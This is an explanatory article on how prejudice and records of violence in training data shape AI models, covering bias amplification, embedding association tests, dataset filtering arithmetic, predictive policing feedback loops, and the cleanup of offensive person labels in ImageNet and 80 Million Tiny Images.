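# Violence and Bias in AI Training Data, and How Datasets Are Curated to Reduce Them

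## How violence and prejudice pass from a dataset into a model

Training data are the texts, images or records that developers use to set an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. People made most of this material for other purposes, as news, forum posts, photo captions or police files, and it reflects how people treat one another. For example, web archives contain threats, slurs and accounts of assault, and arrest records reflect decisions about whom to stop. The term "social violence" covers both, and means harm that people and institutions do to others, as it appears in data.

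Dataset curation means selecting, filtering, rewriting, weighting, documenting and testing training data. For a language model, most of the data goes into pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text from a broad corpus, often drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Post-training then shapes the behaviour of the resulting base model, for example so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Curators can intervene at either stage. Filtering pretraining data changes which patterns the model is exposed to, while refusal training changes how it uses patterns it has already learned.

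### From counts to probabilities

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 images whose captions contain the word "nurse", and 900 of them show women. Training imposes a penalty for each example, and the penalty grows as the model assigns a lower probability to what the example actually contains. If the model gives probability $q$ to "woman", its average penalty under the usual measure, cross-entropy, is

$$L(q) = -0.9\,\ln q \;-\; 0.1\,\ln(1-q)$$

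This loss is smallest at $q = 0.9$, where it equals 0.325. At $q = 0.5$ it is 0.693, and at $q = 0.99$ it rises again to 0.470. Training therefore pulls the model towards the proportion in the data, whether that proportion reflects who works as a nurse, whom photographers chose to picture, or which pictures people chose to caption. The same applies to violent text. If sentences about one nationality mention crime more often than sentences about others, a model that predicts the corpus well has to give crime a higher probability after that nationality's name.

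The skew in the output also depends on how the system uses its probabilities to choose an answer. A system that samples in proportion to those probabilities shows a woman about 90% of the time. One that always returns the likeliest answer shows a woman 100% of the time. This is called bias amplification, a stronger skew in the output than in the data. It can occur without a malfunction when a developer rewards only accuracy, because guessing "woman" for every nurse in this dataset is right 90% of the time, while guessing at random in the right proportions is right only 82% of the time.

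*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies what happens over time when people post model outputs online and developers later scrape them as new training data. The paper proves that if each round adds $m$ examples from people and $k$ from the model, and training adds a skew of at most $\delta$, the total amplification stays below $\delta(m+k)/m$. This limit is $2\delta$ when the two sources contribute equally and $10\delta$ when there are nine model-made examples for every human one. In the paper's language generation experiments, toxicity (a classifier's score for rude, hateful or threatening text) grew over the rounds, but it was much more stable when the model sampled its output than when it searched for the most probable continuation.

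Choosing a single answer for each output explains only part of the amplification. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) measured amplification in image labelling by checking whether activities that lean towards one gender in the training set lean further in the model's predictions. *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (2020) set limits on skew for the same kind of task and counted 173 breaches in the top predictions, but also 109 in the underlying probabilities, before any single answer was chosen. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall et al., 2022) offers a likely reason, finding that amplification occurs mainly when a person's group is easier to recognise than the thing the model has to predict. For example, when a photo shows a worker's face but not their uniform, gender becomes the best available clue to their job.

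This was hard to check in large language models while companies kept their corpora closed. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo, an open model whose pretraining corpus, Dolma, is public. They sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the gendered words that appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female terms than male ones. They then had three versions of OLMo write over three million texts from prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ...". They measured the average distance from an even split between the sexes, which was 0.25 in the corpus (equivalent to a 75–25 split) and 0.35 in the base model's output (85–15).

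Sampling settings explained less than 3% of the variation, so favoring the most likely word cannot account for the rise. Some of it may come from the measurement, since the researchers discarded every generated text that mentioned both genders, which tends to exaggerate a majority. Post-training then changed the results substantially. One tuned version scored 0.21, and the other scored 0.25, the same as the corpus. But the second version now over-represented women in most occupations, which the score does not show because it ignores direction. Manual trades still had the lowest share of women. The researchers also gave the tuned versions questions and the base model unfinished sentences, so the comparison mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of the prompt.

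Settings matter far more in some newer systems. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in a blanked-out text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. One of them, LLaDA, assigned a 66% probability to a story's manager being a woman, but with its default procedure, it made the manager a woman in only 21% of stories. The procedure fixes the words with the highest probability first, and across occupations those words tended to make a man more likely before any pronoun appeared. In a conventional model tested for comparison, always choosing the most likely word raised the share of women only from 78.6% to 81.7%, though this is an average over many occupations, so increases in some could have offset decreases in others.

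### Word embeddings, the first clear evidence

The simplest demonstration that prejudice passes from text into a model uses word embeddings. An embedding assigns each word a vector, or list of numbers, computed from the words that tend to appear near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Differences between vectors capture relations between words, so the difference between "man" and "king" is close to the difference between "woman" and "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that the same arithmetic, applied to a public embedding computed from Google News articles, yields the analogy in their paper's title, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* They note that one might have hoped for little gender bias in the embedding, because professional journalists wrote many of the articles.

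They also explained why counting word pairs is a poor substitute for analysing embeddings. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers mention gender when they find it unusual and otherwise leave it out. A simple count would therefore associate nursing with men. Embeddings draw on all the words that appear around a word, and in the Google News embedding "nurse" lies closer to "female" than to "male". A curator who searches a corpus for explicit statements of a stereotype will likewise miss most of the text that teaches it to a model.

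Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, turned such observations into a test. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how fast people sort words into paired categories. The word embedding association test, or WEAT, takes two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$. For a single word $w$ it computes

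$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b)$$

where the cosine is high for vectors that point the same way. A positive value means that $w$ sits closer to $A$ than to $B$. The effect size compares the two target sets:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

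An embedding computed from 840 billion words of Common Crawl gave $d = 1.81$, out of a maximum of 2, when $X$ was male names (John, Paul, Mike), $Y$ was female names (Amy, Joan, Lisa), $A$ was career words and $B$ was family words. The test checks for chance by reshuffling the words into new sets, and a gap that large appeared in fewer than one in a thousand reshuffles. An earlier study of 38,797 people found the same association with an effect size of 0.72. The two figures are not comparable because the "subjects" of the WEAT are words, so the 1.81 does not mean that the embedding is more prejudiced than the people.

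Caliskan and colleagues also found that the gender associations of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in those jobs in the United States. This makes curation difficult because the model learns accurate facts about the labour market and stereotypes in the same way, and no property of the vectors distinguishes them. Whether an association is harmful depends on its use. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined a search engine that uses such vectors to rank results for a query about computer science, and places John's student page above Mary's even though the pages are identical except for the names.

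Thaler and colleagues cite several studies in which embedding test scores predicted a system's behaviour poorly. The tests also need a model's vectors, which outsiders usually cannot see in a commercial chatbot. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore puts the association task into the prompt, asking a model to write one of two group words beside each word on a list. Eight models that developers had trained to avoid prejudice showed the expected bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. GPT-4 showed little or no bias on standard benchmarks, but in one run it put "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones.

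Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the task on models from 2024 and 2025, with and without written reasoning before the answer. With reasoning, the average score fell from 0.488 to 0.299 on a scale from −1 to 1. Claude's fell from 0.589 to 0.181, while Gemini and Llama showed no significant change. The OpenAI comparison used two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not explain all of the drop there. The associations evidently survive post-training, but some models express them less when they reason first. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, argue that models can also form new biases that don't come from the corpus.

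### Four ways harm enters a dataset

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses two imaginary engineers to show that "biased data" is too vague a diagnosis to act on. One has a smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. The other has a hiring model that rates women as less suitable. He also collects more records of women, but the model does not improve, because the new records, like the old ones, were scored by human assessors who marked women down.

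The content of a dataset can itself be harmful. In *Bias in human data*, Takan, Ergun and colleagues (2023) listed the nearest neighbours of the word "elderly" in three widely used embedding systems. They found insults about bodies and sex in Turkish, and words for illness and poverty in English. Their analysis is qualitative, but the lists show how contempt in ordinary writing becomes attached to a neutral word. Accurate content can also do harm. Women made up 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should reproduce that figure, a question that careful sampling cannot answer.

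Prejudice can also enter a model through labels. Datasets rarely record what their users care about, so they record a substitute, such as arrests in place of crimes, prescriptions in place of pain, or assessors' scores in place of ability. The model learns to predict the substitute, including any prejudice that influenced the person who assigned it. Some labels are themselves insults, even when the photographs they describe are harmless.

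A model can also become biased because of what its dataset lacks. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it did worse on categories such as "bridegroom" when the photographs came from Pakistan or India. Suresh and Guttag note that even a perfectly representative sample can have this problem, because a group that makes up 5% of the population supplies only 5% of the examples, which may be too few to learn from.

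The last route is the curators' own filters. A filter removes whatever resembles the harmful material it was built to find, which may include text in a dialect, a reclaimed slur or an image that shows a woman's body. Filtering can therefore create gaps that the raw data did not have, as OpenAI found when it prepared the training images for its image generator DALL·E 2.

### Representational and allocative harm

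Researchers sort the harms to people into two kinds, a distinction that dates to 2017 work by Barocas and colleagues. Representational harm demeans, stereotypes or erases a group. Allocative harm leaves a group with less of some good, such as jobs, loans or freedom. Suresh and Guttag illustrate the difference with a search engine that shows advertisements about criminal records more often beside African American names. Associating the group with crime is a representational harm even if no one loses a loan, and there is also an allocative harm if a lender refuses someone a loan because of the advertisements.

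*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) describes representational harms as often leading to allocative ones, and adds that researchers seldom test for real-world disparities. Bai and colleagues partly addressed this gap by testing models on hypothetical decisions. They asked GPT-4 to write short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. It tended to recommend the White candidate for the executive post. Across all eight models, the skew in decisions was weaker than the skew in word associations. The task also forced a comparison between two people, a format the researchers chose because psychologists find it most revealing. An employer who scores candidates one at a time might see less skew.

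The distinction affects what a curator should count as success. Deleting slurs from a web corpus addresses representation, but it does little for a defendant whose risk score is based on skewed arrest records, which may contain no offensive words.

### The steps of curation and the arithmetic of filters

Projects differ in detail, but the work generally runs in this order:

1. Select the sources, and decide whose writing, pictures or records to include.
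2. Label the material, by hand or with a classifier, where the task or a later filter needs labels.
3. Filter out what the project does not want, using a blocklist (a list of words or sites whose presence removes a text), a toxicity classifier (a model that learned from human judgements to score how harmful a text is) or a quality filter (which keeps documents that resemble a reference set such as Wikipedia).
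4. Rewrite passages that are worth keeping in another form.
5. Reweight the remainder, giving some examples more influence to correct an imbalance.
6. Document the sources and every removal.
7. Test a model trained on the result, and return to an earlier step if it fails.

Filtering attracts the most attention. Curators judge a filter by its recall, the share of harmful documents it removes, and its precision, the share of removed documents that were harmful. A classifier scores each document, and curators delete those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision.

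If 1% of a million documents are harmful, a filter with 90% recall removes 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful ones. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 harmless documents, it removes another 49,500. About 85% of its 58,500 deletions are then harmless, because harmless documents are so much more common. If 20% of the documents were harmful, the same filter would have a precision of 82%, meaning that 82% of its deletions would be harmful. Raising the threshold removes fewer harmless documents but misses more harmful ones. The higher setting below assumes 70% recall and a 1% rate of false alarms.

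| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents removed | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | 49,500 | 9,900 |
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| Precision | 15% | 41% |
| Harmful documents left in | 1,000 | 3,000 |

A filter with low precision can still be worth using. At the lower threshold, the curators lose 5% of their harmless text but cut the harmful share of the corpus from 1% to about 0.1%, which a project with text to spare might accept. The loss is not worth accepting when the mistakes are concentrated on particular people. Suppose 20,000 of the harmless documents come from a minority group, and the classifier wrongly flags a quarter of them (5,000) because of their dialect. The overall false-alarm rate can still be 5%, with 4.6% for everyone else, so curators will see the damage only if they calculate the rate for each group separately.

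## Police records as training data

A table of crime records may list only an offence, a place and a time for each incident. A crime enters the table only if a resident reports it or an officer notices it, and an officer then records it as a crime. The table therefore reflects crime, patrol routes, officers' decisions and residents' trust in the police, and a model trained on it can't separate these factors.

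Police departments use such models for predictive policing, which forecasts where crime will occur (place-based) or who will be involved in it (person-based). A skewed forecast causes allocative harm when it leads officers to arrest people in one district for conduct that goes unnoticed in another.

*Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) collects examples of police records that do not match what happened. The US Department of Justice has estimated that victims report fewer than half of violent crimes to the police. Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. In New York, some commanders visited crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints, which kept the count of serious crime low. Some officers there planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas. Training data built from these records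 would omit the crimes victims were talked out of reporting and falsely label innocent people as offenders. White-collar crime barely appears in the records, though studies estimate that about 25% of US households have been victims of it. Police departments and predictive systems have concentrated on property crime and violent crime, which have a prevalence of 7.37% and 1.06% respectively.

### Records from departments that broke the law

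Richardson and colleagues looked for US jurisdictions that had developed or used predictive policing while under government investigation or court-monitored reform for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. They found 13, including Baltimore, New York and Seattle. In nine, records from the unlawful period were available to the predictive system, and in the other four the evidence was inconclusive. These findings show that bad records could have entered the systems, but rarely prove that they did, because police departments and vendors disclosed so little about their data.

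The evidence is strongest for Chicago. Federal investigators reported in 2017 that the city's police used unconstitutional force, disproportionately against Black and Latino residents. They also found that officers had filed reports that video contradicted, and that some of these reports led to false arrests and convictions. From 2012 the same department used some version of the Strategic Subject List, which scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. Most of the inputs came from arrest records, whether or not the arrests had led to convictions. The data the city released in 2017 covered 398,684 people. More than a third of them had no arrest on record and had never been a victim of crime, but almost 70% of that group had a high risk score. Among Black men under 30 in Chicago, 56% had a score.

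The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, evaluated an early version of the list and found that it did not reduce gun violence. But people on the list were 50% more likely than similar people to have at least one contact card, the form officers fill in after a street stop. The list was therefore producing new police records about the people on it.

Bad records from one police agency can also reach another agency's predictive software. The sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, where a federal court found unconstitutional traffic stops of Latino drivers, had no known predictive system of its own, but it shared data with nearby police departments that used such software. In New Orleans, the data-mining company Palantir built a system that drew on police reports and interview cards. Richardson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had corrected these records after a federal investigation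 exposed unlawful stops and arrests. The city cancelled the contract in 2018. Court-ordered reforms generally change what officers do from then on but leave the old records in place, where they can be used to train later models.

### A predictive algorithm on Oakland's drug records

Measuring the skew in police data requires an estimate of crime that does not come from the police. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) chose drug crime because a national health survey asks people about their drug use. They estimated how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland, California, by combining the 2011 survey with a synthetic population, a set of simulated residents that matches the city's demographics. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly uniform across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 clustered in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times more drug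 arrests than the areas outside them.

They then ran the city's drug records through an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest US vendors. It borrows from earthquake models, in which one shock raises the chance of another nearby. The predicted crime rate in area $r$ at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_r(t)=\mu_r+\sum_{t_i<t}\theta\,\omega\,e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

where $\mu_r$ is the area's baseline rate, each $t_i$ is the time of a past recorded crime there, $\theta$ sets how much a crime raises the forecast, and $\omega$ sets how quickly the effect fades. Race appears nowhere in the formula, but areas with more records get higher forecasts. Over the days of 2011, the algorithm would have directed police to Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

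In another simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for later forecasts. The algorithm's forecasts increasingly concentrated crime in the targeted areas. Because the 20% figure was assumed, the simulation shows the direction of the effect but gives little indication of its size in a real city.

Critics objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and that it uses crime reports, not arrests. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, also pointed out that the study used none of the company's predictions. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were crime reports and included incidents without an arrest. The study examined drug crime because an independent measure of it existed. The survey locates drug users at home,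 while police record where they find them, and this objection is harder to answer. About 65% of the incidents involved possession, which Lum considers more likely than dealing to happen near home. Some of the 200-fold gap may be real if dealing clusters in particular streets.

### How the feedback loop works

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out mathematically why forecasts can drift away from the true crime rate. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but the records hold 60 incidents from A and 40 from B. One officer visits one district a day and sees a crime there with probability $\lambda$. Crimes in the other district go unrecorded. If the officer picks A with a probability equal to its share of the records, the expected number of new records per day is

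$$\text{A: } 0.6\,\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.4\,\lambda$$

New records arrive, on average, in the same 60 to 40 ratio as the old ones, so the expected skew never shrinks. In any single run, chance moves the share up or down until it settles. Ensign and colleagues show that the final share follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the two starting counts. Here its mean is 60% and its standard deviation is about 5 percentage points. With starting counts of 6 and 4, the mean would be the same but the standard deviation would be about 15 points. The crime rate affects only how fast the share settles, and more years of data don't correct the expected skew.

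The outcome is worse if the officer always goes to the district with the higher count. District B then stays at 40 records. After 100 new incidents, A has 160 of the 200 records (80%). After 900, it has 960 of 1,000 (96%), and its share approaches 100% as more are added. PredPol's practice of flagging the areas with the highest predicted rates resembles this rule more than the proportional one.

Proportional patrols can also become increasingly concentrated in one district if crime rates differ even slightly. With a crime rate of 10% in A and 11% in B, B should get 11/21 of patrols, or 52.4%. If patrols start out evenly split, B supplies that share of new records. But once B's patrols rise to that level, B supplies 54.8% of new records, because it now has both more crime and more officers looking for it. Each increase leads to another, and the model ends up sending every patrol to B.

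Ensign and colleagues found the same pattern when they used Lum and Isaac's data to simulate the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated rates of drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the model moved towards sending all of them there. Giving half the weight to residents' crime reports, which do not depend on where police patrol, reduced the error but did not remove it.

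Their correction discounts each incident by the chance that police were there to see it. Before adding an incident to the records, the department makes a random draw and keeps the incident with a probability equal to the *other* district's share of patrols. In the 60 to 40 example, it keeps 40% of the incidents from A and 60% of those from B:

$$\text{A: } 0.6\times\lambda\times 0.4=0.24\,\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.4\times\lambda\times 0.6=0.24\,\lambda$$

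New records now arrive in proportion to each area's crime rate, and the old skew fades as they accumulate. Incidents that residents report do not need to be discounted. The method changes only the data that go into the software, so a department could apply it without access to the vendor's code. In simulations that applied the method to PredPol's algorithm, forecasts fluctuated around the correct split, though they remained noisy.

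The correction only works if patrols have some chance of going to each district. If officers always go to A, the correction discards every incident they find there and has none from B to replace them. It also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate in every district. If officers in A record twice the share of the crimes they see that officers in B do, the corrected records will eventually show twice as much crime in A, even though the true amounts are equal. The correction also treats an incident based on planted drugs the same as a genuine one. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail once recorded crime no longer reflects actual crime, which is the situation Richardson and colleagues describe.

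### The Los Angeles trial and victim-reported crime

Evidence from actual patrols is more favourable to the software. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop the algorithm, which Lum and Isaac later ran on Oakland's records. Each day, officers received a map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square, and did not know whether the algorithm or a police analyst had chosen them. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

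The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the 249 algorithm days and the 261 analyst days ($p = 0.70$). Arrests inside the target boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but those boxes also had more crime. Arrests as a share of crimes in the boxes were similar or lower, and only the difference in Foothill was statistically significant:

| Division | Analyst's boxes | Algorithm's boxes |
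|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 10.3% | 10.7% |

The trial compares the algorithm with the analysts, so it would miss any bias that the two share. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether the arrests themselves were systemically biased. Arrests also made up only 1.6% of the department's roughly 1.5 million public contacts a year, and the trial had no data on stops and searches. The trial was not a good test for a feedback loop because it lasted less than eight months in each division, and crimes that officers found on algorithm days could enter the records that analysts used on other days.

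Brantingham and colleagues also argue that the simulations used the wrong kind of data. Most place-based systems rely on crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and robbery, so any feedback loop would send police to places where residents are asking for them. PredPol excluded drug offences and traffic citations for a similar reason. This is a good answer to the concern about a runaway loop, because in the model of Ensign and colleagues, patrols have no effect on the data if every record comes from a resident, and the forecast settles at the ratio of reports.

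That ratio can still be wrong. If victims report 60% of burglaries in one district and 40% in another, equal numbers of burglaries again produce records in a ratio of 60 to 40. Richardson and colleagues cite survey evidence that people with a lower opinion of their local police are less likely to report crime. A district that distrusts the police would then get too few patrols, the opposite of the error in Oakland. Callers may also act on prejudice, although a 2018 review by the US National Academies treated racial bias in calls for service as an open question. Officers still decide how to classify what callers report, as the misrecorded assaults in Los Angeles show. Victim reports of burglary are probably a better basis for forecasts than drug arrests, but none of these studies measures how much better. Brantingham and colleagues warn that "pessimism may be warranted" for systems that use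 arrests, discretionary crimes or personal information.

### Use and regulation up to 2026

Some recent predictive policing in the United States uses much more than crime reports. In September 2026, the technology news site Techdirt described a 404 Media investigation into predictive policing units run by the US Border Patrol. The units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data, then pass intelligence to local police, who pull over drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime. These stops can create police records about people who had none.

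The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of their personality traits and characteristics. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the official guidelines count nationality, place of birth, place of residence, number of children and level of debt among these characteristics. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it only took effect on 2 August 2026.

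The word "solely" makes the ban narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. The ban also doesn't cover national security uses or forecasts about places that don't profile individuals, so it would not stop a European force from using a system like PredPol's. A list like Chicago's is closer to what the ban prohibits, though its defenders might argue that prior arrests are verifiable facts.

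Systems that support human assessments count as high-risk and must meet further obligations, including rules on data governance. These obligations were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). In the meantime, such systems can make errors on a large scale. The Dutch probation service used the OxRec algorithm about 44,000 times a year to predict reoffending, until an investigation found that it relied on outdated data and misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. The justice ministry told the service to adjust the algorithm or stop using it.

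In May 2026, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* considered whether the list of banned practices needed to change. Most member states that took part in the consultation saw no need for changes yet, because they had too little practical experience with the bans to judge them.

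## Insults as image labels in ImageNet and 80 Million Tiny Images

An image classifier can only describe a person with the labels it was given. Computer vision researchers used two image collections, ImageNet and 80 Million Tiny Images, for more than a decade. The makers of both took their labels from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. WordNet groups nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges them in a hierarchy, in which a coffee table, for example, is a kind of table. It is meant to cover the language as people use it, including slurs and words for moral failings.

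### From dictionary entry to photograph

Researchers at MIT and New York University built Tiny Images automatically. They sent about 75,000 WordNet nouns to image search engines, kept 79 million of the results, and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. They labeled each image with the noun used to find it.

ImageNet, which dates from 2009, added a human check. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes how its makers collected 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories. Search engines at the time matched queries mostly to captions and tags, and only about 10% of their results were correct. So more than 50,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, went through 160 million candidate images. Each worker saw a category, its definition and a set of images, and clicked on the images that fit the category. An image entered the collection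 once enough workers agreed.

In this check, workers judged only whether each picture matched its label, so they could reject a wrong picture but not an unsuitable label. The check was also lenient, because people tend to answer "yes" when asked whether a picture shows something. The ImageNet team removed categories that WordNet's definitions marked as "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur", but many insults were not marked this way.

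### What the critics found

The researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen brought these labels to wide attention in September 2019. *Excavating AI* (Crawford and Paglen, 2019) counts 2,833 categories under "person" (Yang and colleagues count 2,832). Some were jobs and hobbies, but others included "bad person", "debtor", "kleptomaniac" and many racist and misogynistic terms. A child in sunglasses appeared under "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person", and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane under "snob". The pictures included selfies and holiday photos, taken from search engines without the subjects' knowledge.

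Crawford and Paglen also trained a classifier on the person categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. Visitors uploaded a photo and saw the label the model gave their face, which was often an insult. Few working systems used the person categories, however. Most research relied on the ImageNet challenge set, a subset of 1,000 categories made for an annual competition. Only three of those describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

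Prabhu and Birhane audited ImageNet and 80 Million Tiny Images in *Large image datasets* (2020). They found categories in Tiny Images named after racial and misogynistic slurs. One racial slur was the label on nearly 2,000 pictures, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, and other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester".

"Large image datasets: A pyrrhic win for computer vision?" also examined the pictures in ImageNet's challenge set, where the labels are mostly harmless objects. Face-analysis models found people in 83,436 of the images. A nudity classifier was then used to choose categories for closer inspection, and a check by hand confirmed 62 pictures that were pornographic, voyeuristic or taken up women's skirts, in five clothing categories such as "bikini" and "miniskirt". A reverse image search engine, which finds other copies of a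 picture online, made it possible to identify some of the women in such photographs, including teachers and medical professionals.

Both figures are probably too low. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, a later paper by Yang, Yau and colleagues on the ImageNet team, found at least one face in 243,198 challenge images, nearly three times the earlier count. The 62 pictures came from a search that the nudity classifier had narrowed, so 62 is a minimum.

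### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

The makers of Tiny Images took the collection offline in mid-2020, after journalists asked MIT about the audit. In a letter reprinted by The Next Web (2020), they apologised and asked researchers to stop using the data and delete their copies. They argued that people often cannot make out what a 32-pixel picture shows, so inspecting all 80 million by hand would not guarantee that every offensive one was removed.

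Prabhu and Birhane had recommended a narrower step than withdrawal, which was to delete the offensive categories, as the ImageNet team was already planning to do. At five seconds per noun, one person could have read all 75,000 labels in a little over 100 hours. But deleting categories would have left any offensive picture that a search engine had returned for a harmless noun, and Tiny Images had no record of human checks. The makers' argument is therefore a strong reason not to vouch for the pictures, but it does little to justify withdrawing the dataset just to remove the slurs.

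### The repair of ImageNet

Yang and colleagues on the ImageNet team began their review in September 2018, before either critique appeared. In January 2019 they disabled downloads of everything except the challenge set. That month, Crawford and Paglen noticed 1.2 million photographs of people disappearing.

Twelve graduate students from four countries rated the person categories as offensive, sensitive or safe. Offensive labels were insults in any context, such as slurs and profanity. Sensitive labels could offend if misapplied, and included religions, nationalities, sexual orientations and negative words such as "thief". The students were instructed to mark a label as unsafe if they could think of any reason to leave it out. They rejected 1,593 categories. Yang and colleagues' published counts imply that 438 were offensive and 1,155 sensitive.

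The team then tested whether the remaining labels were "imageable". Crowd workers rated how easily each word brought a picture to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). Each category received 8.8 ratings on average, and the team discarded the answers of workers who did badly on control questions with obvious answers. The median score was 2.60, with "hobbyist" at 1.20 and "rock star" at 4.86. Yang and colleagues recommended against training models on categories that scored below 4.

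| Stage | Person categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| After removing unsafe labels | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| After removing labels that are hard to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

Only 158 of the 2,832 person categories (5.6%) passed both tests. The original plan was to delete the unsafe categories and only advise against using the others that failed. But in March 2021, ImageNet (2021) announced that it had removed 2,702 person categories from the full collection, which would leave 130. ImageNet did not explain in the announcement why this is fewer than the 158 that passed.

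### Why a label has to be visible

The imageability test addresses an error that remains even when every label is inoffensive, because some labels describe things a photograph can't show. Debt isn't visible, but if a collection contains 1,000 pictures labelled "debtor", training rewards a classifier for predicting that label from whatever the pictures happen to share, such as clothing, setting, age or skin colour. It will then label other people debtors because they look similar. The same is true of "criminal". A picture of someone in handcuffs shows an arrest, and the police records in the previous section show that an arrest can be poor evidence of a crime.

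Search engines make the problem worse by returning the most distinctive pictures for a word. Yang and colleagues give the example of "Bahamian", for which ImageNet mostly had photographs of people in traditional costume. Bahamians wear these costumes only on special occasions, but the workers who checked the pictures had no reason to reject them.

One of their experiments shows how readily a model learns from such pictures. They trained a standard image classifier on 143 safe categories, with 700 pictures from each. It was right 63.8% of the time on the categories that were easy to picture and 53.0% of the time on the others. Guessing would be right 0.7% of the time, so the pictures within each of the harder categories must have had a lot in common. Some of the shared features were legitimate clues, as with "folk dancer", which also failed the imageability test. Others were accidents of the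 search. The classifier scored 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because many of the pictures showed artefacts.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the imageability test measures how easily people imagine something, whereas a dataset needs labels that people can verify from a photograph. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, although nothing in a picture of a woman shows whose daughter she is. A strong stereotype can also make a word easy to picture. In an earlier round, the team rated both sensitive and safe categories, and 219 of the 2,394 scored above 4. Only 158 of the safe categories reached that level in the final version, so if the ratings stayed the same, about 60 labels that the students considered sensitive would have passed on imageability alone.

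Even in the categories that passed both tests, the pictures over-represented some groups. In a sample of 13,900 images from 139 categories, people with dark skin appeared in an average of 6.2% of the pictures per category, but in 66.4% of those labelled "rapper". The team proposed an online tool that would balance a category by leaving out some pictures of the over-represented group. The team decided not to publish the gender, age and skin colour it had recorded for each photograph, because an incorrect label could distress the person shown.

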